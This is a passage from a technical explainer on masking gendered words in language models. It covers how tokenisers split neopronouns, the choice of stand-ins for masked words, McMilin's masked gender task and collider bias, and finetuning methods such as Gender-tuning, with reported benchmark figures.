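2. Run each one through the model's own tokeniser twice, once with a space in front and once without.
3. Collect all the resulting token numbers in a female set and a male set.
4. Run the model once on the sentence and read the probability of every possible next token.
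5. Add up the probabilities in each set, which gives P(F) for the female set and P(M) for the male set.

They then calculated log(P(F) ÷ P(M)), adding a tiny constant to each probability to avoid dividing by zero. They repeated the calculation for a control sentence without the stereotyped place or activity and took the difference between the two results.

The procedure is easy to repeat with another tokeniser because it doesn't require knowing the vocabulary in advance. Its weakness is that the third step keeps every token number produced, so if the tokeniser splits a word, the fragments enter the set too. With "stepmother" on the list, a fragment such as "step" would add the probability of "stepped", "steps" and any other word built from it. Short, common words are unlikely to be split, but with a longer list it is safer to keep only single-token forms. The published list also omits "Her"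 and "His", although either could begin the next sentence.

McMilin's tests counted a gendered form only if it was among the model's five most likely tokens, and scored it as zero otherwise. When a model spreads its probability over many words, this cutoff can make a small preference for one gender look like a complete absence of the other.

### How tokenisers split neopronouns

Because neopronouns such as "xe" are rare, byte-pair encoding often splits them. Ovalle, Mehrabi and colleagues (2023), in *Tokenization Matters*, list the splits for Pythia, a family of openly available GPT-type models:

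| Subject | Object | Possessive, as in "her book" | Reflexive |
|---|---|---|---|
| he | him | his | him + self |
| she | her | her | her + self |
| xe | x + em | x + ir | x + ir + self |
| fae | fa + er | fa + er | fa + ers + elf |
| ze | h + ir | h + ir | h + ir + self |
| ve | ver | vis | vers + elf |

"Fae" splits into "f" and "ae", so its forms do not begin with the same piece. Across all the forms counted, "he" and "she" pronouns averaged 1.20 tokens each and neopronouns 1.87. Pythia's tokeniser splits "himself" and "herself", although McMilin counts them as single tokens for BERT and RoBERTa. This may be because the vocabularies differ or because the table lists the words without a preceding space.

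These splits cause both problems described above. If a program hides only the "x" of "xir", the remaining "ir" suggests a neopronoun, because "zir" and "hir" end in the same piece. A researcher comparing "xir" with "his" cannot use the probability of "x" alone, because "x" can also begin words such as "x-ray".

Ovalle and colleagues tested whether the splitting also makes models worse at using neopronouns. Each test text introduced a person and listed their pronouns, then left a blank for the model to fill with a pronoun from a fixed set. The smallest Pythia model chose correctly 97% of the time for people who use "he", 72% for "she" and less than 1% for "xe".

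Their main remedy was to add each form of "xe" to the vocabulary as a whole token. A new token starts with random numbers in place of a learned meaning, so they finetuned the model on Wikipedia biographies in which they had replaced some of the pronouns with forms of "xe". They also tried training only the model's token embeddings and leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Their results for the smallest model, with 10% of the pronouns replaced, separate the effects of the two changes:

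| Vocabulary | Parts of the model trained | Correct for "xe" | Correct for "he" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | None | 0.7% | 96.8% |
| Original | Whole model | 14.5% | 89.6% |
| With whole "xe" tokens | Whole model | 37.8% | 94.8% |
| Original | Embeddings only | 16.8% | 86.5% |
| With whole "xe" tokens | Embeddings only | 53.6% | 85.0% |

Training only the embeddings made little difference with the original vocabulary, while the new tokens more than doubled accuracy in both settings. This is good evidence that splitting is part of the cause, and not just a side effect of the words being rare. The highest accuracy in the study was 58.4%, compared with 14.1% for finetuning with the original vocabulary. The small model reached the higher figure when half of the training data used "xe", a far larger share than in ordinary text.

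The remedy was tested only on "xe", so every other set of neopronouns would need its own tokens and training data. Someone who only wants to mask the pronouns needs neither, if the program replaces them before tokenisation.

### Models without a mask token

GPT-type (decoder-only) models predict each token only from the tokens before it, and most have no mask token because their training does not use one. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, has 50,257 entries: 256 bytes, 50,000 merges and an end-of-text marker. If someone types "[MASK]" into a prompt for a model without a mask token, the tokeniser splits it into pieces like any other text. The model may treat it as a blank if its training data included text about masking, but it has not been trained to fill it in.

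The simplest way to hide gender is to delete the gendered word or replace it with a neutral one. A researcher can also add a mask token to the vocabulary, just as Ovalle and colleagues added "xe", but the new token has no learned meaning until the model is finetuned on it.

There are three common methods for predicting a gendered word. The simplest, which Chen and colleagues used, is to stop the text just before the word and read the probabilities of the next token. This takes one run of the model, but the model can't use any of the text after the gap. Ovalle and colleagues illustrate the problem with a sentence that begins "Casey went to the store for ___ mom". Without "mom", both "her" and "herself" would fit.

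Alternatively, the researcher can write out the sentence once for each candidate and compare the probabilities of the complete sentences. A decoder-only model gives the probability of a sentence as a product:

P(sentence) = P(token 1) × P(token 2 | token 1) × P(token 3 | tokens 1 and 2) × …

Ovalle and colleagues used this method to check whether models chose the right grammatical form of a pronoun. The words after the gap affect the score because an unsuitable pronoun makes them less probable. The method also handles words split into several tokens. If "xir" is split into "x" and "ir", the product includes the probability of "ir" after "x", so the calculation does not treat the pieces as independent. A rare pronoun may still score poorly in any context because it seldom appeared in the training data.

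The third method is to ask for the missing word in an instruction. McMilin put each test sentence into three different prompts, one of which began "The gendered pronoun missing in this sentence". This lets the model read the text on both sides of the blank, but the answer can also depend on how the researcher words the request. The model may also answer with more than one word, so McMilin allowed up to 20 tokens and searched them for pronouns. If there was one pronoun, McMilin used the probabilities at its position. If there were several, McMilin added up the probabilities across the positions and divided by the length of the answer, which makes the figure hard to compare with one from BERT.

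Chen and colleagues found that models finetuned to follow instructions gave almost no probability to words such as "She" directly after the test sentence. They suggest that the chat format shifts probability towards the tokens that mark whose turn it is. They therefore measured these probabilities only in four models without such finetuning, and counted the genders in the other models' written answers.

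## Choosing what stands in place of a masked word

When a program hides a gendered word, it can leave a gap or put something else there. Take two invented sentences, one about a woman and one about a man:

> Her husband says the hospital promoted her.

> His wife says the hospital promoted him.

There are eight common ways to mask them. Done correctly, each turns both sentences into the same text:

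| What the program puts in | Result for both sentences |
|---|---|
| Nothing (deletion) | says the hospital promoted. |
| The mask token | [MASK] [MASK] says the hospital promoted [MASK]. |
| The unknown-word token | (unknown) (unknown) says the hospital promoted (unknown). |
| A fixed word | Person person says the hospital promoted person. |
| A neutral equivalent | Their spouse says the hospital promoted them. |
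| A phrase with both genders | His or her husband or wife says the hospital promoted him or her. |
| A merged token | Hisher husbandwife says the hospital promoted himher. |
| The female form | Her wife says the hospital promoted her. |

All eight hide the employee's gender here. They differ in how much of the grammar and meaning they preserve, and in how closely the result resembles the text the model was trained on. Some are also much easier for a simple program to apply correctly.

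### Grammar and the problem of "her"

Deletion, the mask token, the unknown-word token and a fixed word are the easiest options to apply because the program treats every listed word alike, but they also lose the most information. After deletion, a reader can't tell who spoke or whom the hospital promoted. The two special tokens show where words are missing, but they hide the marriage as well as the gender. The fixed word "person" shows that the missing word referred to a human, but it produces unnatural sentences.

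Neutral equivalents, phrases and merged tokens keep the information about marriage. However, the program has to work out whether each "her" corresponds to "him" or "his". If it always changes "her" to "their", the woman's sentence ends in "promoted their" and the man's in "promoted them". Because this grammatical error occurs only in texts about women, the masking gives a classifier a new gender cue.

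In their study of recommendation letters, Alexander and colleagues changed every male term to its female equivalent. They considered neutral words such as "they" but decided these might disrupt the grammar and sound unnatural. They don't explain why they chose female forms over male ones, but English pronouns make that direction easier. "Him" and "his" both become "her", so a plain word list is nearly always right, except where "his" stands alone and should become "hers". Changing female terms to male ones would mean working out whether each "her" should become "him" or "his".

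Titles are harder to change in this direction, because "Mr" has three female counterparts. If the program turns "Mr" into "Ms" and leaves women's titles alone, "Mrs" and "Miss" will appear only where the original letter had them, and will usually reveal that the person is a woman. Changing those two to "Ms" as well fixes this. Pronouns are far more common than titles, so changing male terms to female ones is still easier overall.

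If every applicant is described as a woman, a model that associates women with nursing will lean towards nursing for all of them. This treats women and men alike but doesn't remove the stereotype, though finetuning on the changed text can correct a shift that affects everyone equally. Using one gender for everyone can also produce phrases such as "her prostate operation", which still reveal the original gender.

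Using "they" causes other problems. The verb often has to change too, from "she is" to "they are", and the sentence can become ambiguous. In "The surgeon thanked the nurses before she left", the surgeon is probably the one who left, but with "they" it could be the nurses. *Gender-Inclusive Grammatical Error Correction through Augmentation* (2023) describes a program that makes the swap only where it finds that the pronoun refers to a clearly singular person. This rule is sensible for producing training examples but less suitable for hiding gender, because every "she" the program skips stays visible.

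A phrase such as "he or she" is usually grammatical, but it makes the text longer and sometimes absurd, as in "Either he or she needs a gynaecologist", an example from the study of such phrases described below.

### How familiar the replacement is to the model

Models tend to be less accurate on input unlike their training data, so an unfamiliar stand-in for a masked word can lower accuracy for reasons unrelated to gender. Much of the evidence comes from research on explaining classifiers, in which researchers remove words to find out which ones affected a decision.

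*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* (2020) rejects the mask token because ordinary finetuning text contains none, and reports that the unknown-word token is also unfamiliar to the model. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (2022) still prefers the unknown-word token to deletion, because deletion pushes the remaining words together. Its example measures attention, the weights that control how much a model draws on one word when processing another. Deleting "is" between "metric" and "amazing" raised the attention between those two words from 0.07 to 0.12, while replacing "is" with the unknown-word token raised it only to 0.08.

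*An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* objects to the mask token for a different reason, which is that BERT was trained to predict the word it hides. When the token is used to hide gender, as in "[MASK] is a nurse", BERT may partly reconstruct "she" from "nurse" and bring back the stereotype that the researcher wanted to keep out.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, compared several stand-ins. They finetuned BERT and RoBERTa on two tasks, judging whether one sentence follows from another and whether a film review is positive, and removed 20%, 50% or 80% of the tokens from the test texts at random. Accuracy fell least when they used the mask token or made the model ignore the removed positions. On film reviews, deletion left RoBERTa up to 4.7 percentage points less accurate than ignoring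 the positions did. Replacing each removed token's numerical representation with zeros left BERT up to 10.5 points less accurate than the mask token did.

The gaps almost disappeared when Hase and colleagues added a damaged copy of each text to the finetuning data. This training raised accuracy on damaged texts by up to 22.9 points and lowered it on intact ones by an average of only 0.7 points. A familiar replacement therefore matters most when researchers mask words only at inference. The gaps would probably also be smaller for gendered words than for random ones, because most texts contain fewer of them. Masking the 5 gendered words in Mrs Adeyemi's 26-word biography would be close to the lightest damage in the experiment.

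The unknown-word token worked less well for Alexander and colleagues. They used it to hide implicit cues from Llama 2, which has no mask token, and the retrained classifier did no better than always answering "man". Their classifiers based on BERT-type models, which used the mask token, did not fall to that level. The unknown-word token may have disrupted Llama 2's training, so the result is weak evidence that the gender cues were gone.

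Mask tokens may lower a model's performance even when it has seen them throughout training. Diffusion language models write text by gradually filling in masked positions, so mask tokens are central to their training. *Masks Can Be Distracting* (2025) reports that adding extra mask tokens to the input lowered the performance of one such model, LLaDA, by up to 23 percentage points, and that of its instruction-following version by up to 27. Adding dots instead lowered it by at most 3 and 10 points, respectively. In a second model, Dream, masks and dots had similar effects. In these tests, the masks were added to the input rather than substituted for words in it.

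#### Neutral pronouns

"They" is an ordinary word, but models have seen it less often as a singular pronoun. Brandl, Cui and Søgaard (2022), in *How Conservative are Language Models?*, measured BERT's perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text less well. Across 384 short English passages, perplexity was 1.49 times as high with "they" as with "he" or "she", and 2.37 times as high with "xe".

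The effect depended on the task. When Brandl and colleagues replaced pronouns with "they" in a test of whether one sentence follows from another, the accuracy of a multilingual BERT fell only from 83.3% to 83.2%. Swapping full stops for exclamation marks changed accuracy by a similar amount. But when a program had to identify whom a pronoun referred to, it was right about 43% of the time for "he" and "she", 28% for "they" and never for "xe". Replacing pronouns with "they" is therefore fairly safe when the model judges a whole text, but much riskier when it has to keep track of several people.

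Newer models handle neutral pronouns better than older ones did, but most still do worse with them than with "he" and "she". *Do They Understand Them?* (2025) cites an earlier benchmark in which models chose a person's stated pronoun correctly 76% of the time for "he" and "she", 31% for gender-neutral pronouns and 8% for neopronouns. *Gender Inclusivity Fairness Index (GIFI)* (2025) found that models such as GPT-4o and Claude 4 used neutral pronouns correctly more often, but most models still did best with "he" and "she", then "they", then neopronouns.

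#### Merged tokens

Moricz (2019) used merged tokens in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Recapture Norms* to study whether the #MeToo movement changed gender norms on Swedish Twitter. Moricz replaced "he" and "she" in tweets with a blank and trained a neural network to fill it in. Because words such as "mum" would often reveal the missing word, Moricz turned "boy" and "girl" into "boygirl" and "mum" and "dad" into "mumdad". First names became "firstname", and the surnames of some famous people became "familyname". Moricz kept words without an obvious counterpart, such as "witch".

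Merging made the pronoun harder to predict, but the network still did much better than guessing. Its AUC was 0.85 with the original words and 0.76 with the merged ones. The AUC is the probability that the network gives a randomly chosen "she" tweet a higher score for "she" than a randomly chosen "he" tweet, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect separation scores 1. Moricz then applied the network, trained on older tweets, to tweets from before and after #MeToo. Its accuracy fell by 1.9% relative to the average, which Moricz interpreted as a weakening of gender norms.

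A merged token keeps useful information, since "mumdad" still indicates a parent, and it fits the grammar because it replaces one noun. Moricz could use such tokens easily because the network learned its word representations from tweets. To use "boygirl" with BERT, a researcher would first have to add it to the vocabulary, as Ovalle and colleagues did with "xe".

### When the model learns to predict the replacement

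So far the replacement has been part of the input. Some researchers instead finetune a model to predict the words of the altered text, hoping to make its output less stereotyped. The replacement then becomes a training target, so a bias score may improve simply because the model has learned to repeat it.

#### Ten to a hundred examples

Thakur, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Get a Gender Makeover*, tested how few examples this takes. They masked the gendered words in a collection of passages and selected the 10, 50 or 100 passages where BERT most strongly preferred one gender. Next they replaced the gendered words, using one of three methods:

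- Naive masking puts "person" in place of every gendered word.
- Neutral masking uses equivalents such as "they" and "schoolkid".
- Random-phrase masking uses phrases such as "he or she" and "either girl or boy", in random order.

Finally, they finetuned BERT to predict the replacements from the surrounding text.

They used two benchmarks, StereoSet and CrowS-Pairs. StereoSet gives the model a stereotypical, an anti-stereotypical and a meaningless way to complete a text. Its stereotype score is the percentage of cases in which the model prefers the stereotypical option to the anti-stereotypical one, so 50 is ideal. Its language score is the percentage in which the model prefers a meaningful option to the meaningless one, so 100 is ideal. CrowS-Pairs contains pairs of sentences that differ mainly in the group they mention, such as one about women and one about men. Its score is the percentage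 of pairs in which the model prefers the stereotypical sentence, so 50 is again ideal.

| Finetuning on Wikipedia passages | StereoSet stereotype score | StereoSet language score | CrowS-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.3 | 84.2 | 57.3 |
| Neutral words, 10 passages | 60.3 | 84.0 | 55.5 |
| Neutral words, 100 passages | 60.8 | 83.6 | 56.5 |
| Random phrases, 10 passages | 59.4 | 80.3 | 54.6 |
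| Random phrases, 100 passages | 58.0 | 78.7 | 54.5 |

Random phrases reduced both bias scores slightly but made BERT worse at choosing meaningful words. Thakur and colleagues attribute this decline to the odd-sounding sentences, and advise against using this kind of substitution on a whole dataset. Neutral words had little effect, good or bad. The gains on CrowS-Pairs are uncertain, because in a related table the result for ten passages with random phrases had a standard deviation of about 3 points over three runs.

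The study also reports a combined StereoSet score, and neutral masking with ten passages does best on it. But that version is slightly worse than unmodified BERT on both scores the combined one is meant to summarise, so the combined score is hard to trust.

Naive masking can produce a misleadingly good score. In a separate test with 100 examples from StereoSet, it brought the CrowS-Pairs score to 50.6, almost exactly the ideal. Its perplexity was 1.0, the lowest possible value, in all three runs, probably because BERT had learned to answer "person" every time. "Person" is not a correct answer in CrowS-Pairs, but if a model gives both "he" and "she" almost no probability, its preference between them can become close to random. The StereoSet stereotype score, which depends less on predicting gendered words, was still 59.5.

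The published examples raise a similar doubt about random phrases. BERT filled the blanks in a sentence about someone caring but bad at their job with "she" before finetuning and "he" afterwards. A few hand-picked sentences are weak evidence, but finetuning seems to have reversed the model's preference rather than removed it.

#### Half a million tokens

Bartl and Leavy used far more text, taking 514,000 tokens of web pages, news and Wikipedia and keeping only lines that contained a word to replace. In one version they replaced only gendered nouns, so "newsmen" became "reporters", and in a second they also changed pronouns to singular "they". They then finetuned GPT-2, RoBERTa-large and PHI-1.5, a small Microsoft model, on each version.

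Besides CrowS-Pairs, they used the benchmarks RedditBias and HONEST. RedditBias compares how well a model predicts matched sentences from Reddit, such as a stereotype about someone's mother and the same sentence about their father. A negative score means the model predicts the stereotype more easily. HONEST has the model complete openings such as "the sister should work as a" and measures the percentage of completions that contain hurtful words.

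The results after three passes through the data were mixed:

| Model | Finetuning text | CrowS-Pairs (ideal 50) | RedditBias, gender (negative = stereotyped) | HONEST (ideal 0%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | None | 56.9 | −1.28 | 14.0% |
| GPT-2 | Neutral nouns | 54.6 | −1.54 | 11.0% |
| GPT-2 | Neutral nouns and pronouns | 54.2 | −1.54 | 12.4% |
| PHI-1.5 | None | 55.7 | −1.83 | 7.9% |
| PHI-1.5 | Neutral nouns | 51.9 | −2.72 | 8.4% |
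| PHI-1.5 | Neutral nouns and pronouns | 51.9 | −2.71 | 9.3% |
| RoBERTa | None | 60.2 | −0.50 | 3.5% |
| RoBERTa | Neutral nouns | 52.9 | −1.61 | 1.2% |
| RoBERTa | Neutral nouns and pronouns | 49.0 | 0.22 | 2.8% |

CrowS-Pairs scores improved for every model, but PHI-1.5's scores on the other two benchmarks got worse. RoBERTa's RedditBias score with neutral nouns and pronouns was −2.62 after one pass and 0.22 after three, so stopping earlier would have led to the opposite conclusion. The changes on CrowS-Pairs are also smaller than they look, because its gender portion has only about 260 pairs, and GPT-2's best result differs from its starting point by seven pairs.

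Repeating the replacements could account for part of the improvement. A model that has learned to use "they" gives less probability to "he" and "she", which could affect its CrowS-Pairs score in the same way as naive masking. On HONEST, any harmless completion improves the score, including a neutral job title copied from the finetuning text. But CrowS-Pairs also improved when Bartl and Leavy left the pronouns unchanged, so repeating "they" can't be the whole explanation. A more serious weakness is that Bartl and Leavy did not finetune the models on the same text without replacements, so some of the improvement may come from the extra training itself.

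#### Medical abstracts

Schaefer and Roberts (2025), in *Gender-Neutral Large Language Models for Medical Applications*, did include that comparison. They took 379,000 abstracts of medical papers from 1965 to 1980 and looked for pronouns that refer to someone identified by occupation, as in "the surgeon … his time". Meta's Llama 3.1 identified whom each pronoun referred to and classified that person. Pronouns for doctors and nurses in general became "they", while those for patients stayed the same, because a patient's sex can matter medically. This changed 1,400 abstracts, fewer than 1 in 250.

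They then trained one BERT model, called MOBERT, on the altered collection and another on the original. They tested the models on 50 sentences from later abstracts, ten for each of five occupations. In each sentence, the models had to fill in a masked pronoun with a form of "he", "she" or "they". MOBERT chose "they" in 70% of sentences, and the model trained on the original collection chose it in 4%. BERT without medical training chose it in 40%.

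The gap between 70% and 4% shows that very few edits can change a model's choice of pronoun. It does not show that MOBERT is less biased, because the score counts the word the researchers inserted. A model that always answered "they" would score 100%, even if it still associated surgeons with men when it had to choose between "he" and "she".

The results by occupation suggest that some of the stereotype remained. MOBERT chose "they" in all ten sentences about physicians and all ten about surgeons, but in only three of the ten about nurses. Schaefer and Roberts attribute the difference to how often each word appeared in the altered abstracts. Yet "practitioner" appeared about as often as "nurse" (68 times against 64), and MOBERT chose "they" in six of its ten sentences. With so few sentences, that gap could be due to chance, but the association between nurses and "she" may also have been harder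 to change.

### Which option suits which purpose

The mask token is a good default for hiding gender from a BERT-type classifier. It requires only a list of words to mask, and finetuning on masked text accustoms the classifier to the token. Deletion is adequate for simple classifiers that count words and ignore their order, but it has little advantage for other models.

For a model without a mask token, changing male terms to female ones keeps the text fluent and avoids most of the trouble with "her". It is a poor choice for text that people will read, because it misstates the gender of any men described. Neutral equivalents are better for human readers and for tasks where it matters that someone is a parent or a spouse. Producing them requires a program that can analyse grammar, and someone should check a sample of its output. Merged tokens preserve the same information with less effort,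 but are practical mainly for a model that learns its vocabulary from scratch.

If the model has to predict the gendered word, the mask token should appear only in that word's place. Other gendered words that refer to the same person need a different stand-in, so that the model doesn't have to fill several blanks at once. Moricz's combination of a blank for the pronoun and merged tokens for the other words is a good pattern.

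To change what a model writes, neutral rewriting is more promising than substituting "person" or "he or she", because the model learns from sentences that people might use. The test should include sentences that state someone's gender, where "they" may be wrong, and should compare the probabilities of "he" and "she" separately from that of "they".

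## Masking gendered words during finetuning

Masking gendered words during finetuning removes information from a model's input and also changes what the model learns, with effects that depend on what it has to predict. An occupation classifier trained on masked biographies has less chance to rely on gender. In McMilin's masked gender task, the model has to predict the gender of the masked words, so it learns to use whatever other clues the text contains.

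### The masked gender task as a finetuning procedure

McMilin finetuned five models in these steps:

1. Choose the texts. From about 730,000 Wikipedia biographies, McMilin kept the roughly 105,000 that gave a birth date and a birthplace and contained at least one listed word. About 320,000 Reddit posts from 2006 to 2016 also contained at least one.
2. In some runs, add a fact to the beginning of each text: the person's birth date or birthplace, or the subreddit (the Reddit forum) where the post appeared.
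3. Replace every listed word with a mask token.
4. Label each masked position "male" or "female", according to the word it hides.
5. Train the model to choose the right label at each masked position.

McMilin finetuned three of the models from BERT-base on the biographies, adding the birth date for one, the birthplace for another and nothing for the third. The other two were versions of RoBERTa-base finetuned on the Reddit posts, one with the subreddit and one without.

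With an invented birth date added, Mrs Adeyemi's biography becomes:

> 1984. Mrs Adeyemi is a nurse. [MASK] trained in Leeds and works nights in intensive care. [MASK] [MASK] runs a bakery, and on Sundays [MASK] teaches ballet.

The right labels are "female", "female", "male" and "female". The third is "male" because that mask hides "husband". "Mrs" is not masked because McMilin's list has no titles.

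A demo that McMilin published on Hugging Face includes code for preparing the data, which makes clear how the training loss works. The loss is the number that training reduces, and in this task it has roughly this form:

loss = −Σ w(yᵢ) × log p(yᵢ | masked text)

Here yᵢ is the right label at masked position i, p is the probability that the model gives it, and w is a weight. The sum covers only the masked positions. The code labels all other positions −100, so the training program ignores them.

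The weights correct for an imbalance in the Wikipedia data, which has about five times as many male tokens as female ones. A model that always answered "male" would be right about 83% of the time. When the demo's models were trained, errors on female words were therefore weighted 1.5 or 5 times as heavily as errors on male words. The demo uses a shorter list of seven word pairs, so the settings for the five models above may have been different.

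### What the finetuned models learned

McMilin tested the models on underspecified sentences such as "[MASK] was a teenager, in 1953." For each year, McMilin averaged the probability of a female answer over 36 sentences, then measured how closely these averages followed the order of the years.

Other sentences named a country or a subreddit instead of a year. The countries were the bottom ten and top ten in a World Economic Forum ranking of gender equality. The subreddits ranged from those with the smallest share of female commenters to those with the largest.

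| Test sentences vary | Added during finetuning | Correlation with female answers | Rise per step (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Date | Nothing | 0.929 | 0.558 |
| Date | Birth date | 0.936 | 0.616 |
| Country | Nothing | 0.763 | 0.817 |
| Country | Birthplace | 0.752 | 0.591 |
| Subreddit | Nothing | 0.452 | 0.243 |
| Subreddit | Subreddit | 0.494 | 0.345 |

The correlations for male answers are the same with a minus sign, because the two probabilities always add up to 100%.

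A high correlation means that the predictions follow a straight line closely, but the line may not be steep. The countries have a lower correlation than the dates, but a rise of 0.817 points per step adds up to about 16 points between the first country and the twentieth. McMilin expected the added facts to strengthen the associations. They did slightly for dates and subreddits, but adding the birthplace reduced the difference between the first and last countries to about 11 points. Adding the birth date may have made little difference because Wikipedia biographies usually give it in the opening sentence.

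McMilin used the finetuned models as a rough upper limit on how strongly a model could link gender to date or place. Each was finetuned on one task and one dataset, while a model's original training covers every kind of word and usually many kinds of text. Unmodified BERT and RoBERTa showed weaker associations, though their correlations between date and female pronouns were still above 0.75.

The limit is expected but not mathematically guaranteed. The finetuned models were also smaller than the unmodified ones, and McMilin notes that keeping only texts with a listed word adds another selection effect of unknown size.

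### Why hiding gender teaches weaker associations

A model learns most from the predictions it gets wrong. Suppose the right label is "female" and the model gives it probability p. The loss at that position is −log p, and training raises the model's score for "female" in proportion to 1 − p. If the text contains an obvious cue such as "Mrs", p might be 0.99, so 1 − p is only 0.01 and training changes very little. If the cue is masked, p might be 0.3, which makes the adjustment 70 times as large.

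That adjustment strengthens the influence of any clue in the text that the model can use to predict "female". Most of these clues are coincidences in a single biography, and their effects cancel out over thousands of others. The effect of a recent birth date remains, because biographies of people born recently contain more female words.

In *Underspecification in Language Modeling Tasks*, McMilin calls this a "method of last resort". The text lacks the right evidence, so the model has only weak clues to rely on, whereas in ordinary shortcut learning the right evidence is in the text but the model relies on something easier.

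#### How selection links date and gender

The link between recent dates and female words comes from the selection of people for Wikipedia. Suppose that 10,000 women and 10,000 men were born in 1801, and the same numbers in 1981. These figures for who gets a page are invented:

| Birth year | Women with a page | Men with a page | Women's share of pages |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1801 | 1 | 9 | 10% |
| 1981 | 20 | 30 | 40% |

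Statisticians call this effect collider bias. When two unrelated things both affect who enters a dataset, they appear related within it.

A model finetuned on these pages reduces its loss by learning the 10% and 40% figures, although half the people born in each year were women.

#### The toy model

McMilin illustrates the argument with a small simulation in which every variable is a number. G stands for gender, W for something unrelated to it such as date, X for the text and Y for the pronoun. Each N is a separate random draw from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

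- G = 10 × N₁
- W = 5 × N₂
- S = 1 if W + G + N₃ > 20, and 0 otherwise
- X = W + γG + N₄
- Y = γX + G + N₅

Only cases with S = 1 enter the dataset, which is about 4% of all cases by calculation (McMilin gives about 5%). Setting γ to 1 makes the task well specified, because the text then contains information about gender and helps determine the pronoun. Setting γ to 0 removes both of these links and leaves the task with no evidence about gender.

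The paper plots the results without giving correlations, but they follow from the equations:

| Correlation between | All cases | Selected cases |
|---|---|---|
| W and G | 0 | −0.69 |
| X and Y, well specified (γ = 1) | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| X and Y, no evidence about gender (γ = 0) | 0 | −0.66 |

A case is included only if its total of W and G is high, so a case with a low W needs a high G. This makes W and G negatively correlated among the included cases. If a high W means a recent date and a high G means being a man, entries with early dates are mostly about men, as on Wikipedia.

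Selection creates the whole relationship between text and pronoun when the text contains no evidence about gender, but it only somewhat weakens a strong relationship when the task is well specified. The simulation shows that the mechanism can work, but not how much of a real model's behaviour comes from selection, because McMilin chose the numbers.

McMilin also argues that reweighting the same data can't recover the true relationship when the text contains no evidence about gender, because the dataset has no information about the people it excludes. The correction has to come from outside the dataset, for example from census figures or an assumption that gender does not vary with date.

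### What missed words do to the learning

McMilin expected gendered words missing from the list to weaken what the models learned about date and place. In Mrs Adeyemi's biography, "Mrs" makes three of the four labels easy to predict, and a model that has learned what "husband" usually implies can probably infer the fourth. The model then learns to use titles from the biography and learns little about dates. Incomplete masking therefore makes the task less underspecified, so models learn weak associations less well.

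The Hugging Face demo offers some evidence for this. McMilin finetuned one model with each person's name added to the beginning of the biography, then tested it on sentences with different dates. The dates had almost no effect on its predictions, while they had the most effect on the model finetuned with birth dates. McMilin thinks the link between names and gender was strong enough to crowd out subtler ones. The evidence is informal, since McMilin tried only a handful of sentences.

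McMilin's list has no names, which also complicates the idea of an upper limit. Wikipedia biographies nearly always open with a name, so even the models with nothing added probably had a strong cue to gender in most texts. If names and titles had been masked too, the finetuned models might have learned stronger links to date and place.

For an occupation classifier, by contrast, a leftover "Mrs" adds to the bias that masking was supposed to prevent.

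### Predicting masked words does not remove bias

Finetuning a model to predict masked gendered words can strengthen its gender associations, and does not in itself remove them. The loss is lower when the model predicts the word or label that was in the original text. If most nurses in the data are women, a model that predicts "female" after "nurse" gets a lower loss than one that ignores the occupation. McMilin finetuned models to reveal such associations, and the finetuned models had stronger ones than the unmodified models.

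To reduce the associations, researchers have to change something besides the masking. They can change the words the model is trained to predict, as Thakur and colleagues did when they replaced "she" with neutral words or phrases. They can also change the mix of training texts. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) kept BERT's usual random masking and continued the training on gender-balanced data.

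A third option is to change the loss function. *Reducing Gender Bias in Word-Level Language Models with a Gender-Equalizing Loss Function* (Qian, Muaz and colleagues, 2019) adds a term that pushes the probabilities of male and female words closer together. It reports less bias and slightly worse predictive performance.

*LLM Bias Detection and Mitigation through the Lens of Desired Distributions* (2025) uses a loss that measures how far a model's predictions for each profession are from a chosen gender distribution. On its own, this loss reduced bias but made the models worse at predicting masked words. Adding the ordinary masked language modelling loss improved those predictions, and in BERT-base the reduction in bias stayed about the same or became slightly larger.

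### Gender-tuning

Ghanbarzadeh, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Gender-tuning*, combined the prediction of gendered words with finetuning on an ordinary classification task. For each batch of training texts, their method works as follows:

1. Find the gendered words, using Zhao and colleagues' lists, and mask them.
2. Have the model predict a word for each mask and put the predictions into the text.
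3. Have the model classify the altered text, for example as a positive or negative film review. The right answer is the label of the original text.
4. Update the model using a weighted sum of the two losses.

The sum is:

joint loss = α × word-prediction loss + (1 − α) × classification loss

They tried values of α in steps of 0.1 and found that 0.7 worked best on every dataset, which puts most of the weight on predicting the words. In one review, "he" and "actor" had become "She" and "actress" by the third pass through the data. Texts without gendered words go straight to classification.

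They finetuned BERT and RoBERTa on three tasks. SST-2 has 67,000 sentences from film reviews, CoLA has about 9,000 sentences that the model must judge as acceptable English or not, and QNLI has 108,000 pairs made from a question-answering dataset.

#### The bias scores

To measure bias, they used the Sentence Encoder Association Test (SEAT). It puts words into bland sentences such as "This is a [word]" and compares the model's numerical representations of them. One test asks whether career words are closer to male words, and family words closer to female ones. For each career or family word w, the test calculates:

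s(w) = average similarity to male words − average similarity to female words

The bias score is the average s for career words minus the average s for family words, divided by the standard deviation of s. A score of 0 means the two averages are equal. Ghanbarzadeh and colleagues averaged the absolute values of the scores over six tests on careers, mathematics and science.

The table also includes three comparisons. "Random masking" masks 5% of each text's tokens at random. "Two stages" first trains the model to predict gendered words, then finetunes it on the task. "Classification loss only" alters the gendered words as usual but drops the word-prediction loss.

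| Model and task | Ordinary finetuning | Gender-tuning | Random masking | Two stages | Classification loss only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, SST-2 | 0.291 | 0.176 | 0.331 | 0.318 | 0.395 |
| BERT, CoLA | 0.181 | 0.096 | 0.343 | 0.551 | 0.406 |
| BERT, QNLI | 0.365 | 0.091 | 0.178 | 0.383 | 0.168 |
| RoBERTa, SST-2 | 0.630 | 0.461 | 0.605 | 0.616 | 0.596 |
| RoBERTa, CoLA | 0.210 | 0.166 | 0.201 | 0.273 | 0.518 |
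| RoBERTa, QNLI | 0.350 | 0.230 | 0.290 | 0.265 | 0.331 |

Gender-tuning had the lowest average in every row, and accuracy on the tasks rose by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. The two-stage score was higher than the score with ordinary finetuning in four of the six cases, which fits the argument that predicting gendered words doesn't remove bias.

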